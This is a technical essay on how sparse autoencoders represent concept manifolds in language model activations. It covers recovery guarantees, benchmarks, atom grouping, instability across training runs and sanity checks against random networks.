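At each step, the idealised method picks the atom with the largest inner product with the part of the point not yet explained. Suppose a point is a weighted sum of the $k$ right atoms, and the largest weight has size $w$. The atom with that weight has an inner product of at least $w-(k-1)\mu w$ with the point, because each of the other right atoms can cancel at most $\mu w$. A wrong atom has an inner product of at most $k\mu w$. The method therefore picks a right atom if $1-(k-1)\mu>k\mu$, which is the condition in the theorem.

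For $k=4$ the bound is $1/7\approx0.14$, so every pair of atoms must be within about 8 degrees of a right angle. Random directions in a high-dimensional space can satisfy this. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.09, which is below the bound.

### Do real dictionaries meet the condition?

Trained dictionaries are much less spread out than random ones. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The cosines were substantially higher than for random directions, and in some SAEs, 10 to 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. The condition fails for every $k$ above 1 when cosines are that high.

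However, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a single close pair can raise the maximum and make a dictionary look worse than it is. It recommends the Babel function instead, which adds up an atom's overlaps with a group of others. The argument above uses only overlaps that involve the manifold's own atoms, so a close pair elsewhere in the dictionary doesn't affect it. In the Gemma Scope SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, the close neighbours were "dead" atoms that never became active.

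A more basic obstacle is that an SAE's weights can't be negative, so it needs at least three atoms to cover a circle around the origin if they all lie in the circle's plane. Among any three lines through a point in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, so $\mu$ is at least $1/2$. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be less than $1/3$ for $k=2$, and it avoids this conflict only because its idealised method allows negative weights.

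Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the same problem in trained SAEs. The dictionaries often contain pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions (cosine close to −1). To address this, the researchers follow earlier work by Zhu and colleagues and keep the $K$ weights with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative.

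The theorem also covers only one manifold at a time, whereas a real activation contains many concepts. The same argument would guarantee the right choice of 64 active atoms only if $\mu<1/127\approx0.008$. No dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions can meet this condition, because the Welch bound implies that at least two of its atoms overlap by 0.0146 or more.

These guarantees cover every possible combination of atoms, but most combinations never occur. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider only the atoms used by a single activation or by a pair of activations. They require these atoms to be distinct enough for the length of a weighted sum to stay close to the length of its list of weights. They prove that the weights are then nearly unique, provided the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and report that the dictionaries of their modified SAEs approximately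 satisfy the condition. They also prove that a perfectly stable dictionary isn't enough without such a condition, because for some dictionaries two SAEs can share every atom and reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms for the same input.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

To test SAEs against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They gave each manifold a random orientation in 128 dimensions and rescaled it to the same typical size. Each test point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

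To measure how well the SAE captured each manifold, they selected a few atoms one at a time, choosing those whose directions could explain the most variance in the manifold. They kept only the weights of those atoms and checked how well the result matched the manifold's true contribution. The match was best when the SAE had about 4 active atoms. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and the SAE shattered them. With many more, redundant atoms became active at each point and diluted the manifolds.

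The best value, four active atoms, is puzzling because an SAE with only one active atom per manifold can't fully capture all four manifolds. They span about 2.6 linear dimensions on average, so capturing all four would take 10 or 11 atoms, even if weights could be negative.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model. Its 48 manifolds span roughly 126 linear dimensions, so they nearly fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. If SAEs find compact groups of atoms only for a narrow range of settings here, we have little reason to expect them to do so in a language model layer with more superposition, where nobody knows the manifolds in advance.

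### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: the standard type with a sparsity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active atoms over a batch of tokens), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each atom) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and every type except the standard one had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active atoms. Of the 25 SAEs they list, they analyzed only the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

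The inputs covered nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, years and days of the week. Most were short templates, such as "They are 40 years old", with 99 to about 4,000 examples per concept. For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues again added atoms one by one and measured the variance explained. It kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's number of linear dimensions, then levelled off. They conclude that SAEs dilute these manifolds rather than capture them.

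The atoms have tuning curves over the concept's range, as many neurons do. When the concept was the calendar year, many atoms responded to a particular last digit, so they were active once every ten years rather than over a single range of years. Others tracked the decade. The model may represent a year as the sum of a decade part and a digit part, in which case the SAE has separated two real components.

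The days of the week raise a similar doubt. Individual atoms specialised in individual days, which looks like shattering if the days form a continuous loop. But Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that the days are seven separate states. If so, one atom per day is the right description and there is no curve to recover. We can't tell which is true from the pattern of atoms alone, because an SAE can tile a continuous loop in the same way.

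The evidence for dilution comes from one layer of one model and is averaged over concepts and SAE types. Still, it shows that good overall reconstruction doesn't produce compact groups of atoms, even when little varies across the inputs except the concept.

### Grouping atoms that belong together

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many atoms, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. The cosine between atoms is a poor guide, because two atoms that span a plane can be at right angles, and so can two that tile distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead. They set $s_i=1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if not, and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

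$$P(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly atoms $i$ and $j$ depend on each other given the states of all the others. Suppose an atom for business emails makes both a "Monday" atom and an "invoice" atom more likely to be active. Those two are then active together more often than chance, but their coupling is zero if the email atom fully explains this correlation.

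Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, because their atoms are active together. Shattered ones should produce negative couplings, because when one atom is active the others are not, and diluted ones should produce a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign, then use PCA to check whether each group's weights vary in only a few directions.

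On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active atoms. Four manifolds should need 10 or 11, which is within that range. On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had specified, for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. This is the best evidence so far that SAEs can lead researchers to unknown concept manifolds, although it is a single example.

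Bhalla and colleagues themselves call such grouping a workaround. Atoms that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Dilution, which is what they found in practice, gives the least distinct pattern of couplings. They compared grouping methods on Llama using only nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature, and the Ising model did about as well as simply counting how often one atom is active when another is.

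The method can't fully separate atoms that share a manifold from concepts that tend to occur together. December and Christmas depend on each other directly, so their atoms should be coupled even if they belong to different manifolds. The method also needs a lot of text to detect negative couplings. With 64 of 32,768 atoms active at a time, an average atom is active on about 0.2% of tokens, so two unrelated atoms are both active on only about four tokens in a million. If two atoms are never active together in a million tokens, that is fairly weak evidence that one rules out the other.

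### Could a few manifolds use up the dictionary?

If tiling always reduces the loss a little further, a larger SAE might keep adding atoms to common manifolds instead of learning rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving it $n_i$ atoms reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. One more atom for concept $i$ then reduces the total loss by an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. In the best allocation this gain is the same for every concept, so

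$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta>\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one atom grows in proportion to the dictionary size, $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the atoms as the dictionary grows, and the number of concepts found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts because a single common manifold with a slowly falling loss absorbed so many of the atoms.

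Whether this happens in practice depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which nobody knows for a real model. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough that this could happen. But when they let the points' distance from the origin vary, as it would if a concept could be strong or weak, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per linear dimension. They consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds don't distort real SAEs.

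That argument may depend on the type of SAE. The tests used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which switch an atom on when a weighted sum of coordinates passes a threshold. With a fixed threshold, an atom covers a wider arc when activations are stronger, which probably spoils the tiling. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k atoms with the largest sums. Scaling an activation up barely changes their order, so a TopK SAE might still tile the manifold.

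To estimate $\alpha$, they looked at how often atoms in Gemma Scope are active. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequency fell with a slope of −0.57 to −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from this. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither estimate is reliable, because atoms may not correspond one-to-one to concepts.

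The nearest-neighbour cosines in Gemma Scope are more direct evidence. Very few atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Atoms spaced evenly around a circle get that close only when there are at least 26 of them, so if thousands were crowded onto one low-dimensional manifold, these cosines should have shown it. Ten atoms around a circle have neighbouring cosines of only 0.81, so tiling by a moderate number of atoms could still be common.

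### Atoms that change between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared only 30% of their atoms. If atoms corresponded to fixed parts of the network's representation, the two SAEs should have shared most of them. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent across random starts than TopK SAEs.

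Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could be why SAEs learn different atoms in different runs, since many sets of atoms can tile the same curve equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms and 64 active, and counted an atom as recurring in another run if that run had an atom whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

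The unstable atoms from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, as if the runs had used different axes for the same region, so these atoms were not simply noise. But removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable atoms did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms to allow for how rarely they are active.

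This fits Bhalla and colleagues' explanation only loosely. The subspace of the unstable atoms has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 coordinates. That is lower than the 80% for stable atoms but far higher than the dimension of a single concept manifold, so the subspace could at most be a combination of many such manifolds.

Tiling a circle differently in each run wouldn't make its atoms unstable by this measure. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. If four or more atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so each atom has a match in the other run however the two tilings are rotated. In three dimensions, an atom can lack a match. If the other run has six atoms pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes, an atom midway between three neighbouring ones has a cosine of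 only 0.58 with each. Manifolds can therefore explain unstable atoms only if the manifolds span at least three dimensions, or if the atoms tilt out of the plane or cover it unevenly.

Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Different SAEs consistently recovered the other 80 directions, but the atoms for the plane recurred from one SAE to another only about a quarter of the time. A single atom placed at random in the plane would match about a quarter of the plane's directions, so these SAEs apparently didn't spread their atoms around it.

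Massive activations also cause some instability, because the atoms that build the dominant direction do so differently in each run. But Delisle and Tan found that these atoms make up only about 1% of the dictionary.

Different SAEs do capture similar manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues compared several SAEs for the same layer and found that their atoms matched poorly, but their weights for inputs from a single concept manifold had closely matching geometry. The similarity is encouraging but not very surprising, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve their shape.

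### What good reconstruction proves

If $K$ atoms reconstruct each activation exactly, the point cloud lies in a finite collection of $K$-dimensional wedges, so no part of it has more than $K$ dimensions. With $K=64$, this limit gives only weak support for a low-dimensional description of a whole layer, because it is well above the neighbour-based estimates of about 20 dimensions and far above the one or two dimensions of a typical concept manifold.

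The limit also applies only to what the SAE reconstructs. Delisle and Tan's SAEs with 64 active atoms left unexplained 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first principal component, and the unexplained part could have any number of dimensions. There are about $10^{200}$ ways to choose 64 atoms from 32,768, so the wedges can fit clusters or branching trees as easily as smooth surfaces.

Good reconstruction also does not show that the atoms are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on sums of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. The data contained no curves, so an SAE can miss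 most of the true structure even when its assumption of straight directions is correct.

On Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because an atom can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result shows that SAEs can score well without their atoms moving far, but not that random atoms would be enough.

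Networks with random weights provide a stricter control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32 active atoms on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed activations from both about equally well. A second language model could also describe what activates an atom about as accurately for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction and description accuracy were both much worse when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

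SAEs may do well on random networks because these networks still give the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can assign atoms to words. In support of this, atoms in random models remained specific to one or a few tokens in later layers, while those in trained models responded to a wider variety. Success with few active atoms may therefore reflect the repetition of words in the text and be only weak evidence of what the network has learned.

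An atom's stability between runs is better evidence of learned structure than how easy the atom is to describe. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, although descriptions of the atoms could still score highly.

Bhalla and colleagues do not report testing for concept manifolds in an untrained network. If the templates differ only in the month and the embeddings are random, the months should not form a circle, because nothing makes January's embedding resemble February's. With ordinary text, a circle might still appear in the average activations for each month, since even random attention mixes in the seasonal words that accompany it.
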